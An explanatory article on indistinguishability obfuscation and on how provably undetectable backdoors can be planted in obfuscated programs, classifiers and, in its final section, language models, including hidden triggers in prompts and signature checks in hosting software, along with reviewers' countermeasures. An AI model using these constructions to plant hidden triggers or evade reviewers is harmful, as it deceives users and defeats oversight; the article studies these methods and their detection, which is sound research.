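Diamond iO also requires more trust because it relies on three assumptions: LWE, a form of private-coin evasive LWE, and a new assumption called all-product LWE. For general programs, its proof also uses an idealized model of a pseudorandom function. The counterexamples found by Hsieh and colleagues do not automatically break Diamond iO, but they are a reason for caution about its private-coin evasive LWE assumption.

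PSE, an Ethereum research group working on this approach, aims to obfuscate programs with at least 64 input bits in 2026. Its roadmap, *Machina iO*, lists the project as 10% complete. For the third quarter, PSE planned either a demonstration at about that size or an estimate of the hardware it would require. Halevi and colleagues handled more input bits in 2017, but they evaluated whole programs with an encoding that later proved insecure for that purpose. Diamond iO uses the same encoding only to prepare the input.

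In *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose obfuscating a circuit by making many small random changes that each preserve its function. This approach uses neither lattices nor bilinear maps. They compare the process to heating a physical system until its original arrangement is lost.

The circuit must first be reversible, able to run backward as well as forward. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Vitalik, 2026) describes a version built from a gate that reads two wires and flips a third unless the first is 0 and the second is 1. Two copies of this gate in a row cancel out, so an obfuscator can insert such pairs anywhere. It can then repeatedly replace a few neighboring gates with a different group that has the same effect. Other steps protect the extra wires that reversible circuits need, because a reviewer could otherwise set those wires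 to unexpected values and learn how the program works.

No one has shown that breaking local mixing would require solving a well-known hard problem. Its supporters compare it to the hash functions in everyday use, which also lack such proofs and earned trust by surviving decades of attacks. They hope AI can do a comparable amount of testing in a few years. But similar attempts to hide keys inside software have a poor record, and local mixing, unlike a hash function, has to preserve the behavior of a program that somebody else wrote.

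Some special cases of iO may become practical sooner. On November 23, 2026, David Tse of Stanford University and two colleagues released a design for witness encryption, in which the solution to a puzzle unlocks a message. Torpey (2026) reports in *Stanford Professor's Crypto Research Could Make Bitcoin More Anonymous* that the researchers describe it as practical on an ordinary laptop. iO can be used to build witness encryption, but there is no known way to build iO from a witness encryption scheme, even a fast one.

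### Do Anthropic's lattice results affect iO?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, found by one of its AI models. LWE is a lattice problem, so the result could matter for iO.

The algorithm applies to structured lattices. The corresponding versions of LWE use polynomials instead of ordinary numbers, which makes encryption faster but gives attackers a pattern to exploit. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack needs a particular algebraic structure called a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, and that the ring's degree must be extremely large. For lattices of fixed rank over such rings of degree *n*, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time as *n*^O(log *n*), far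 less than exponential. Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, or in non-quantum attacks on mainstream systems of either type. The panel added that other findings in the release strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, concludes that the research does not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices.

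The LWE assumption in the construction by Jain and colleagues uses integers modulo a prime, without the polynomial structure, so Anthropic's algorithm does not break any of their four assumptions. A quantum attacker would not need it anyway, because Shor's algorithm already breaks SXDH, one of the four. The three-assumption version of the construction does not use LWE.

The effect on the newer lattice-based candidates is less certain. Hsieh and colleagues also state CRO with ordinary numbers, so the algorithm does not apply to it directly. But CRO, evasive LWE and all-product LWE all give the attacker more information than plain LWE does, and no one appears to have published an analysis of whether Anthropic's techniques could exploit it. CIRG does not discuss obfuscation. A designer who switched to structured lattices to save time would also have to consider the new attack, especially because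 obfuscation tends to need larger parameters than ordinary encryption.

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 bears on a different assumption, that local pseudorandom generators are secure. Each output bit of such a generator depends on only a few seed bits, so finding the seed is a satisfiability problem that OpenAI's algorithm can solve in subexponential time. But some subexponential attacks would not break the assumption. It fails only if attackers can get below 2^(*n*^β) time for every positive β, which requires a much larger improvement than beating exponential time. The algorithm is also no threat at realistic sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster of its two versions amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

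## How an obfuscated program can hide a planted trigger

The iO guarantee does not directly cover a clean payment checker and a backdoored one, because they give different verdicts on the triggering file. A vendor can get around this by using an intermediate program that computes the same function as the clean checker but whose code looks like the backdoored one. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) proved that a backdoor planted this way is undetectable if iO and pseudorandom generators exist.

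### From a clean checker to a backdoored one

Let *C* be the honest payment checker, written as a circuit. Let *r* be a field of *k* bits in the payment file, and let *G* be a pseudorandom generator that stretches *k* bits to 2*k* bits. For any constant *y* of 2*k* bits, let *C*_y be a program that computes *G*(*r*), accepts the file if the result equals *y*, and otherwise does whatever *C* does. The vendor pads *C* with idle gates until it is as large as *C*_y. Now compare three obfuscated programs:

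1. **Clean:** iO(*C*), the padded honest checker.
2. **Dead test:** iO(*C*_y), where *y* is a random string of 2*k* bits.
3. **Live test:** iO(*C*_y), where *y* = *G*(*s*) for a random seed *s* that the vendor keeps secret.

The live program has a backdoor, since it accepts any file in which *r* equals *s*.

The clean and dead-test programs almost always compute the same function. A random *y* is an output of *G* with probability at most 2^−*k*, and when it isn't, no value of *r* passes the test. The two circuits also have the same size, so iO guarantees that no efficient reviewer can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

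The dead-test program and the live program differ only in how the vendor chose *y*. As with the unobfuscated version of this test, a reviewer who could tell them apart could also tell the generator's outputs from random strings, which no efficient procedure can do. The only new requirement is that the obfuscator be efficient, because using the reviewer to test a string *y* requires first building and obfuscating *C*_y.

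A reviewer could tell the clean program from the one with the live trigger only by noticing a difference at one of these two steps, and cannot notice one at either.

The argument works for any misbehavior. Instead of accepting the file, *C*_y could switch to a completely different program, as it does in the version by Kalavasis and colleagues. *C* also does not have to ignore *r*. The vendor could read the trigger from the last digits of 39 payment amounts, which have 10³⁹ combinations, more than the 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit seeds.

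### Adding up the reviewer's advantage

Let α be the largest advantage an efficient reviewer can have against the obfuscator, and γ the largest advantage against the generator. The reviewer's advantage in telling the clean program from the live one is then at most

α + 2^−*k* + γ.

For *k* = 128, the middle term is about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹. The generator's term is larger, because a reviewer can guess seeds and run the program on them. With *q* guesses, the chance of hitting *s* is *q*/2¹²⁸. A reviewer who had made a trillion guesses every second since the Big Bang would have a chance of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. If no attack on *G* does better than guessing and α is much smaller than that, this reviewer would win the coin-flip game with probability about 0.5000000006. The value of α depends on the obfuscator's security settings, which the vendor chooses separately from *k*. No known obfuscator with a good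 security argument is fast enough to use.

In this game, the reviewer must decide whether a program is an obfuscated honest checker or an obfuscated backdoored one. The reviewer may know *C*, *G*, the position of *r* and exactly what the backdoor would do. Only the seed and the obfuscator's random choices are secret. A more elaborate construction by Christiano and colleagues, which uses puncturable functions, defeats an efficient reviewer even if the reviewer also receives the triggering input.

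### Why the proof needs a generator

The dead-test program is possible because most strings are not outputs of *G*, although nobody can efficiently tell which ones are. A one-way function may lack this property. If every string is an output of the function, every choice of *y* creates a working trigger, so the vendor has no harmless program to use as the intermediate step.

Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why a hard satisfiability problem is not enough to hide the trigger. The vendor needs average-case hardness, which a pseudorandom generator guarantees but the NP-completeness of satisfiability does not. The vendor might plant a formula whose solution is the trigger, hoping that reviewers cannot tell it from a formula with no solution. But for any particular formula that has a solution, there is a fast reviewing program that has the solution built in and only has to try it.

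The generator is a separate assumption, because iO alone does not imply that any problem is hard. However, only the proof needs *G*, and the program that the vendor obfuscates doesn't have to contain it. Suppose that no other seed gives the same output as *s*. Then "accept if *r* = *s*" and "accept if *G*(*r*) = *G*(*s*)" are the same condition. If the two versions are padded to the same size, iO hides which one the vendor obfuscated. The plain comparison is therefore as hard to detect after obfuscation as the version that uses *G*, even though *s* is written openly in its original source.

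### Honest programs must be obfuscated too

The proof compares the backdoored program with an obfuscated version of the honest one. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume an "honest obfuscated pipeline", in which honest developers train a model, obfuscate it and then release it. If honest vendors normally deliver readable code, the result doesn't protect whoever plants the backdoor, because a reviewer can catch every backdoor of this kind by flagging all obfuscated programs, without understanding any of them.

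Suppose a fraction *p* of honest vendors use the same obfuscator as the planter. A reviewer who flags every obfuscated program catches all the backdoored ones and wrongly flags a fraction *p* of the honest ones, for an advantage of 1 − *p*. No efficient reviewer can do noticeably better, because the obfuscated programs all look alike. The advantage is 0.999 if one honest vendor in a thousand obfuscates, 0.5 if half do, and zero if all do. A bank can make *p* zero for its own purchases by buying only readable code.

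Honest vendors also have to pad their programs. Obfuscated code can reveal the approximate size of the original, so a reviewer who knows how large the honest version should be could otherwise notice the backdoor's extra code. The padding must leave room for the generator, the comparison and the planted behavior. This could be a small addition to a large program, but a backdoor that switches to a second complete language model might double the size.

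An honest vendor might also have a reason to include a secret trigger. Barak and colleagues showed that iO defeats watermarks (hidden marks that let a vendor identify a program) that leave the program's function unchanged, because a customer can remove them by obfuscating the program again. They suggested that a vendor could instead change the output on one random input and use obfuscation to hide the change. For example, each customer's copy could return a different serial number on a secret input, so that the vendor could trace a leaked copy. Such a program would have the same structure as a backdoored one, but its trigger would be harmless.

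A reviewer may be unable to tell from the code which version of a program is the original. Christiano and colleagues give an example with functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose an attacker learns the trigger and then chooses both versions. The attacker can make the original return 1 on the trigger and the altered version return 1 on some other random input, so the attack removes a special response to the trigger instead of adding one. A reviewer who receives either the original with a random input or the altered version with the trigger can only guess which it is, even with unlimited time. To rule this out, Christiano and colleagues require the attacker to choose the original function before learning the trigger.

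### When unreadable code is normal

Many honest programs are hard to read because, as Kalavasis and colleagues point out, software companies often distribute binaries, the machine code that a computer runs, without the source. Reverse engineers still routinely work out what machine code does. Kaspersky's researchers, for example, recovered the exact procedure that Gauss used to check for its trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they describe Microsoft Office's binary code as being as inscrutable as black-box access. If a vendor compiled *C*_y without obfuscating it, a patient analyst could find the comparison with *y*.

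Websites often send browsers minified code, which has short variable names and no unnecessary spaces. It still performs the same operations in much the same order, and a formatting tool can restore the layout. Code generated by other software can be harder to follow. For example, a parser may consist mostly of large tables that a tool generated from a grammar. But a reviewer can read the grammar instead and use the tool to regenerate the tables.

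Minified scripts and ordinary binaries are also hard to read, so rejecting every program that is hard to read would mean rejecting many honest ones. The proof, however, compares two outputs of the same indistinguishability obfuscator, so it needs honest programs that have been through that obfuscator. Its output would still be conspicuous among minified scripts or ordinary binaries.

Trained neural networks are the most favorable case for someone planting a trigger. Their weights are long lists of numbers that nobody can read like source code, so a bank that wants to use one can't insist on a readable model. But the proof does not cover ordinary trained weights either. In the method of Kalavasis and colleagues, the developer converts a trained network into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The proof requires honest developers to do this too. A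 network straight from training would probably look very different, so showing that a backdoor can be hidden among ordinary networks requires another argument.

### Why the original source is not enough

Suppose the vendor also gives the bank the readable source of *C* and says the obfuscated program came from it. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong with *C*, the obfuscated program may still hide a trigger, because the proof holds even when the reviewer knows *C*. Checking whether two arbitrary circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete, and testing both on random files has a negligible chance of hitting the trigger.

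The source becomes useful if the reviewer can rebuild the program from it. The easiest solution is to compile *C* and run that version instead of the vendor's. If the bank needs an obfuscated program, perhaps because it will give copies to customers who must not see the source, it can obfuscate *C* itself.

Alternatively, the vendor can disclose the random choices its obfuscator made. The reviewer runs the same obfuscator on *C* with those choices and compares the result with the delivered program bit by bit. A match proves that the delivered program computes the same function as *C*, because the obfuscator preserves the function whatever random choices it makes. A mismatch is a good reason to refuse the program, though it does not prove that the vendor planted anything.

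The same comparison works for ordinary binaries if the reviewer has the right compiler and settings, and the compiler produces identical output each time. For a neural network, rebuilding means repeating the training with the same data and random choices, which can take as much computation as the original training. In every case, the reviewer must still check that the source contains no planted trigger.

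### When the trigger only has to be hard to find

The three-step proof needs an intermediate program because iO covers only equivalent programs. Barak and colleagues also defined a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation (diO), that would make the intermediate program unnecessary. Suppose that no efficient algorithm, given the source of two programs of the same size, can find an input on which they differ. Then diO guarantees that no efficient reviewer can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

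With diO, a vendor could use any one-way function *f* and go directly from *C* to a program that accepts when *f*(*r*) = *f*(*s*). Finding a file on which the two programs differ would require finding an input that *f* maps to *f*(*s*), which is hard because *f* is one-way. Any backdoor whose trigger is hard to find in readable source, including one based on digital signatures, would therefore be undetectable after obfuscation.

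In 2014, Boyle, Chung and Pass, in *On Extractability Obfuscation*, their name for essentially the same notion, proved that iO already provides this guarantee when the two programs differ on at most polynomially many inputs. A binary search shows why this is true when they differ on just one input, *x*\*:

1. Treat inputs as numbers and choose a threshold *t*. Build a program that behaves like the backdoored version on inputs below *t* and like the clean version on all others.
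2. If *x*\* is below *t*, this program is equivalent to the backdoored version. Otherwise, it is equivalent to the clean one.
3. Pad and obfuscate the program, and show it to a reviewer who can supposedly tell clean from backdoored. By the iO guarantee, the reviewer responds as they would to the version it is equivalent to, which reveals whether *x*\* is below *t*.
4. Repeat with a new threshold, halving the range each time.

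For a file of 8,000 bits, this method finds *x*\* in 8,000 rounds. If the reviewer is only slightly better than chance, each round needs many freshly obfuscated copies. So a reviewer who could detect the difference would give us an efficient way to find *x*\*. If *x*\* is hard to find, no such reviewer exists.

The search can fail when the programs differ on exponentially many inputs. As *t* increases, the reviewer's answers might shift by a tiny amount at each of these inputs, so that no single threshold produces a noticeable change. Boyle and colleagues left open whether iO is enough in this case.

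The payment checker can easily fall into the open case. A trigger of 128 bits in a file of 8,000 bits leaves 7,872 bits free, so as many as 2⁷⁸⁷² files could contain it. If the vendor instead made one complete file the trigger, the backdoor would work only for one fixed set of payments. The proof with a pseudorandom generator avoids this problem because the clean and dead-test programs give the same output on every input.

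### The evidence against unrestricted diO

Versions of diO studied in 2013 and 2014 also give the reviewer extra information related to the two programs. The guarantee applies if a differing input is still hard to find with that information. In 2014, Garg, Gentry and colleagues gave evidence in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption* that no obfuscator can provide this guarantee for all programs and all extra information.

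Their example uses two programs, *C*₀ and *C*₁, that contain the public key of a signature scheme. *C*₀ always returns 0, while *C*₁ returns 1 if given a message with a valid signature and 0 otherwise. Finding an input on which they differ therefore requires producing a valid signature.

The extra information is an obfuscated tool that contains the private key. The tool takes the code of any program *P* up to a certain size, computes a short hash of the code, and signs the hash. It then runs *P* on the hash and the signature, and returns *P*'s one-bit output. The tool returns 0 for an obfuscated copy of *C*₀ and 1 for an obfuscated copy of *C*₁, so a reviewer who has it can always tell the two apart.

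But the tool never outputs a signature. Each use reveals at most one bit about a signature, and the tool signs a different message for each program. If the tool's code reveals nothing more useful, nobody can find an input on which *C*₀ and *C*₁ differ. The diO guarantee then applies to these two programs, yet the reviewer can tell them apart, which is a contradiction.

Garg and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that an obfuscator can protect this tool. If they are right, unrestricted differing-inputs obfuscation (diO) is impossible. They argue that their conjecture is easier to test than the claim that diO is possible, because anyone who breaks a proposed version can prove it by producing a valid signature. They knew of no such attack on the obfuscators available at the time.

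This is much like the impossibility proof for VBB obfuscation, in which a reviewer also learns something by giving the program's code to another program. Like that proof, it doesn't help reviewers find real backdoors, because only someone with the private key can build the tool, and whoever planted the backdoor has no reason to give it to a reviewer.

Ghazi, Ilango and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy*, describe iO as widely believed and diO as "controversial". They add that all the negative results about diO rely on contrived extra information or contrived ways of choosing the programs. One response is public-coin diO, which applies only if an input on which the two programs differ is hard to find even for someone who knows all the random choices used to generate them. This excludes the example by Garg and colleagues, because those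 choices reveal the private key. Ghazi and colleagues also report some evidence against public-coin diO in special cases.

Public-coin diO can hide a planted trigger even though the trigger is itself a secret random choice. Suppose *f* is a one-way permutation and the vendor draws *y* directly at random. Nobody knows the trigger of the program that accepts when *f*(*r*) = *y*, so public-coin diO makes that program indistinguishable from the clean one. If the vendor instead draws *s* at random and sets *y* = *f*(*s*), *y* has exactly the same distribution, so the reviewer still can't tell the program from the clean one, even though the vendor now knows the trigger.

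## Undetectable backdoors in neural networks

Nobody expects to understand a neural network's weights by looking at them, so odd-looking weights are no reason to reject a model. Training also usually begins with random numbers from a known distribution, often a Gaussian (the bell curve). Someone who controls those numbers can replace them with others that only look random, and cryptographers have long experience producing such numbers.

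Much of the work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. Ordinary networks have many of them. A backdoor in this setting is usually a secret key that lets its holder turn any input into an adversarial example.

### A signature check in any classifier

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a backdoor based on digital signatures to any classifier. Part of each input serves as a message, and the rest as a possible signature on it. A signature check runs alongside the original classifier and overrides its output whenever the signature is valid. In their loan example, the company that trained the classifier could sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling each customer which low-order digits of the application to change so that the bank approves the loan.

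If one-way functions exist, no efficient tester who can only run the classifier can detect the backdoor's signature check. Even someone who has all the weights cannot find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not disguise the check, so a reviewer who can read the weights can see it and reject the model. With some lattice-based signatures, the check fits into a network four layers deep, and adding it to a deeper network does not increase the depth.

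Each signature is valid only for the application that carries it, so seeing triggered applications does not help anyone make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable. Their definition compares an attacker who has only the classifier with one who can also request triggered versions of inputs they choose. The second attacker must have at most a negligibly higher chance of producing a new adversarial example. The comparison is needed because anyone can find adversarial examples for many classifiers without a key.

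A planter can make a backdoor that survives further training by the bank. The planter can rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a proportional increase in size, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it. This holds for every training objective. But it would also give the planter away, since a customer who tried to retrain the network would find that it did not change.

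### Changing only the random numbers

The same paper contains a backdoor that survives white-box review. It applies to random Fourier feature models, which have one hidden layer of *k* units. The classifier's answer is the sign of

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + … + *w*ₖ cos(2π(*g*ₖ·*x* + *b*ₖ)),

where *x* is the input. An honest developer draws each vector *g*ᵢ from a Gaussian and each number *b*ᵢ uniformly, and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ.

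The planter draws the random vectors from a different distribution, chosen so that adding one secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the whole sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. The planter then trains the output weights honestly on the data the customer specified.

Telling the two distributions apart is a version of the learning with errors problem that uses real numbers. If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers, no efficient reviewer can tell the distributions apart, even with all the weights and the training data. A proof that the developer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not expose the backdoor either, unless it also covered the random numbers the algorithm used.

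Undetectable backdoors are also a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a classifier resists adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers that have no adversarial examples. Someone who can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method can produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient procedure can distinguish it from a robust one.

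Goldwasser and colleagues give a second version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. The planted weights vary slightly more than they should along one secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting such a direction, a problem called sparse PCA, is hard under the planted clique conjecture, which is that it is hard to spot a moderately large group of mutually connected points added to a random graph. The reviewer's advantage goes to zero as the network grows, but the proof does not show that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense.

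Unlike signatures, both of these keys can be reused. The holder adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues report a more basic flaw in the key to the cosine network and credit its discovery to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An efficient attacker without the key can make stronger adversarial examples than its holder can. The proof of undetectability is still correct, but the key gives its holder no real advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues had compared the changes made with the key to the much larger ones typical of naturally occurring adversarial examples, but had not analyzed what someone deliberately searching for better examples could find.

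### Combining secrecy with triggers that nobody can reuse

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They considered using indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) but judged its guarantee too weak. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues overcame this limitation by using a pseudorandom generator and assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their models.

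Kalavasis and colleagues use a trigger with two parts, both placed in the least significant bits of the input. One is the secret seed, which is required for the proof of undetectability. The other is a signature on the remaining bits. An observer can copy the seed from a triggered input but cannot sign a new one. They write that this protection also depends on the obfuscation, because the network would otherwise expose the signing key. That seems to be a mistake, since the network checks signatures with the public key and does not need the signing key.

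The method works for any trained network whose output does not change too abruptly with its input. This condition limits the rounding errors when the planter converts the network to a circuit and back. The planter can make the trigger's change to each input number arbitrarily small and still bring the output arbitrarily close to a chosen value.

Text has no least significant bits in which to hide a trigger, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, a way to hide bits in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. They do not build one, but as an illustration they suggest deliberate typos, with a correct spelling for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. Hiding a 128-bit seed this way would require 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled, which a reader would notice. They also leave open how to make triggers for language models non-reusable.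 The construction is theoretical because indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), on which it relies, is still far too slow to use.

### A random first layer with a secret direction

The construction that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 needs no obfuscation and allows deep networks. The network must satisfy three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input, a list of *n* numbers, by a matrix *A* of independent Gaussian numbers. The result is a shorter list of *m* numbers, and training never changes *A*.
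2. The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a limited factor.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first constraint has a precedent in machine learning, where engineers shorten data with random matrices, which roughly preserve the distances between points. The second is more restrictive. It excludes ReLU units, which turn all negative values into zero, but allows "leaky" ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a small constant. No later layer can have fewer outputs than inputs, which rules out a typical classifier with ten output classes. The constraints suit networks that compute embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that similar inputs get similar lists.

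The key is a secret vector *z* whose entries are all +1 or −1 and for which *Az* is almost zero. For any input *x*, *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*, so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for both inputs and produce nearly the same output. Unlike the earlier backdoors, which made similar inputs produce different answers, this one makes different inputs collide, so a system that compares embeddings to recognize matching images could wrongly report a match.

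To plant the backdoor, the trainer chooses *z* first and then draws the rows of *A* from a Gaussian, restricted to rows whose product with *z* is tiny. The rest of the training is unchanged.

Bogdanov and colleagues define the key's strength as a ratio of two distances between outputs. The numerator is the smallest distance that an efficient attacker without the key can achieve for any pair of different inputs, and the denominator is the largest distance that the key holder ever gets between the outputs for *x* and *x* + *z*. A strength above 1 means that the holder can bring outputs closer together than any efficient attacker without the key can. They prove that the strength is at least about 2^(*n*/*m*), divided by a polynomial factor and by the distortion of the later layers. The statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(*m*/*n*), up to a logarithmic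 factor.

The bound on strength assumes that general lattice problems are hard in the worst case, so Anthropic's algorithm for structured lattices does not undermine it. In a typical honest matrix, the product of a row with a vector of +1s and −1s has size about √*n*. The best known efficient algorithm finds a vector that reduces all *m* products to about √(*m*/*n*) times that size, while the planted vector reduces them to about 2^(−*n*/*m*) times that size.

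### Why the planting leaves so little trace

There are 2ⁿ vectors of +1s and −1s. For any one of them and a small κ, the product with a random row is at most κ times its typical size in absolute value with probability roughly κ, and all *m* products are this small with probability roughly κᵐ. An honest matrix therefore has about 2ⁿκᵐ such vectors on average. If κ is a little above 2^(−*n*/*m*), this number exceeds 1, so suitable vectors already exist for honest matrices and the planter does not have to create an anomaly.

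Planting still slightly changes how likely each matrix is. A matrix with twice as many suitable vectors is twice as likely to result from a random choice of *z*. If *N*(*A*) is the number of suitable vectors for *A*, the backdoored procedure produces each matrix with its probability density under the honest procedure, multiplied by *N*(*A*) and divided by the average of *N*. The two distributions would be identical if *N* were the same for every matrix. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that *N* varies little relative to its average, which gives the bound on the distance between the distributions.

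An efficient reviewer can come close to this bound by adding up the squares of the entries. For an honest matrix, the sum averages *mn*. Planting the backdoor removes almost all the variation along *z*, one of *n* directions, from each of the *m* rows, which lowers the average to about *mn* − *m*. The sum normally fluctuates by about √(2*mn*), so the drop is hard to see in a single network.

For *n*/*m* = 50, ignoring logarithmic and polynomial factors, the bound on the distance is √(1/50), or about 0.14. Even a reviewer with unlimited computing power then wins the coin-flip game with probability at most 0.57. The strength is 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. More compression helps the planter in both respects. At *n*/*m* = 200, the bound falls to 0.07 and the strength rises to 2²⁰⁰. But more compression also makes the model less useful, because the first layer discards more information. At *n*/*m*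 = 50, that layer would reduce a 784-pixel picture to about 16 numbers.

At *n*/*m* = 50, the sum of squares shifts by about a tenth of its standard deviation, which gives a reviewer an advantage of about 0.04. This is far from negligible, and it matters if a vendor sells many networks. A reviewer who adds up the results for 1,000 networks, each with its own matrix, sees a shift of about three standard deviations and can tell an honest vendor from one that always plants backdoors about 94% of the time.

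The ignored factors can also be large. With *n* = 5,000 and *m* = 100, the polynomial factor is about 700, which reduces the guaranteed strength to about 1.6 × 10¹². Leaky ReLU units commonly multiply negative values by 0.01, which reduces the bound by a factor of 100 for every layer. After six layers the guaranteed strength is about 1.6, and after seven the theorem guarantees nothing. The backdoor might still work well in such a network, and whoever planted it could restore the guarantee by compressing more.

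### The same inputs exist in honest networks

Networks without a planted backdoor also contain exploitable inputs, and the planter's only advantage is knowing *z*, which they chose before drawing the matrix. A reviewer with unlimited time could tell whether the obfuscated payment checker had a backdoor, because the clean version accepts no invalid files and the backdoored version accepts some. With the networks, the same reviewer would find exploitable vectors in either one, but could not tell whether anyone knew them beforehand.

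A buyer can protect itself better by controlling where the first layer comes from. If the bank draws the matrix itself and gives it to the trainer, then under the lattice assumption nobody has a key of this kind. The trainer could still plant a different backdoor in the later layers.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also use the key to prove ownership of a network. The trainer publishes *z*, and anyone can run the network on *z* and on the all-zeros input to confirm that the outputs nearly match. But the key is reusable, so publishing it lets everyone create collisions. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing that the trainer knows the key without revealing it.

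### Testing the idea on pictures of clothes

As a demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale pictures of clothing, 28 by 28 pixels each. The first layer reduces the 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. A linear classifier using the embeddings has about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for linear models alone. They then added a scaled-up copy of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The new picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's embedding was. Making the pictures grayer beforehand, to leave room for the change, reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

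The mechanism works, but the network is too small for the theorem to establish much about it. The ratio *n*/*m* is only about 3.1, so √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57 and 2^(*n*/*m*) is about 8, before dividing by a polynomial factor of roughly 450. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the actual statistical distance. By the calculation above, a reviewer should get an advantage of about 0.16 just by adding up the squares.

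They also tested single matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows. The planted vector gave outputs of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. But outputs this short make the planted vector statistically detectable. Even with 10 rows, an honest matrix has fewer than 10⁻⁶⁰ such vectors on average, so a reviewer who could try all 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities would recognize a planted one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient reviewer could, but leave the question open. If the planter makes *Az* too small, LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, recovers the key.

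### Image classifiers that people actually use

Two papers from May 2026, both cited by Bogdanov and colleagues, try to plant similar backdoors in standard image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from an already trained classifier and change only its final, fully connected layers. They add a faint signal along secret sparse directions and cover it with random noise. If sparse PCA is hard, any efficient reviewer's advantage over guessing in distinguishing the result from the same classifier with only the noise added goes to zero as the layers grow wider.

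The comparison with a noisy classifier is the weak point. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise almost never changes the classifier's answers, so any sound detector must treat the noisy version as clean. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training does not naturally produce weights with this noise. As with obfuscation, if honest developers do not add the noise, a reviewer can flag it with few false alarms. Anyone with the original weights can also see at once that somebody altered them.

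In experiments on three types of network and three image datasets, the trigger's average success rate ranged from 61% to 99.6%. Three existing detection tools had a mean advantage of only 0.12. Further training on 1% of the original data removed much of the effect in some cases and almost none in others.

However, the backdoor often made the classifier noticeably less accurate. For ResNet-18, a common image network, average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images fell from 86.8% to 78.3%, while the noise alone had no measurable effect. Judging by the reported averages and spreads, a reviewer who rejected every copy below 85% would catch about nine in ten backdoored copies and reject almost none of the others. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as layers become very wide, but it shows that the guarantee does not cover networks of this size. The accuracy test would be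 much weaker for a vision transformer, whose accuracy on the same images fell by only 0.2 points. The test also requires knowing how accurate the classifier should be.

A trained network must represent the difference between two classes to tell them apart. Eggen and colleagues strengthen the network's response along the direction that represents this difference, rather than adding a random direction. They then compute a change to the input that pushes it from one class toward the other. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can detect the change in the weights, assuming the reviewer cannot train clean models for comparison.

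They also applied each trigger to the unmodified network, and the results show why it is important to measure how much a backdoor adds. In one test on images of blood cells, the trigger never worked on the unmodified vision transformer and worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one. In a test on cars and trucks, the trigger already worked 91% of the time on the unmodified network, and the backdoor raised this only to 95%.

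### What this means for language models

The oldest theorem applies most widely, because its signature check works for any classifier and most users of commercial language models have only black-box access. A prompt is long enough to hold a signature, and a company that hosts a model could put the check in the surrounding software without changing the weights. Users who can only send prompts would have no efficient way to find it.

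The proofs cover much less when a model's weights are public. The random-feature and Gaussian constructions need a layer that keeps its initial random values, but developers train every layer of a typical language model. The first layer of a language model usually looks up a learned list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and later layers do not satisfy the bi-Lipschitz constraint. The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues covers language models only if they are obfuscated.

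Eggen and colleagues also discuss a 2024 design by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No efficient reviewer can find an input that activates this backdoor, even with access to the weights. But the design is not fully white-box undetectable, so a reviewer may still detect that a backdoor is present.

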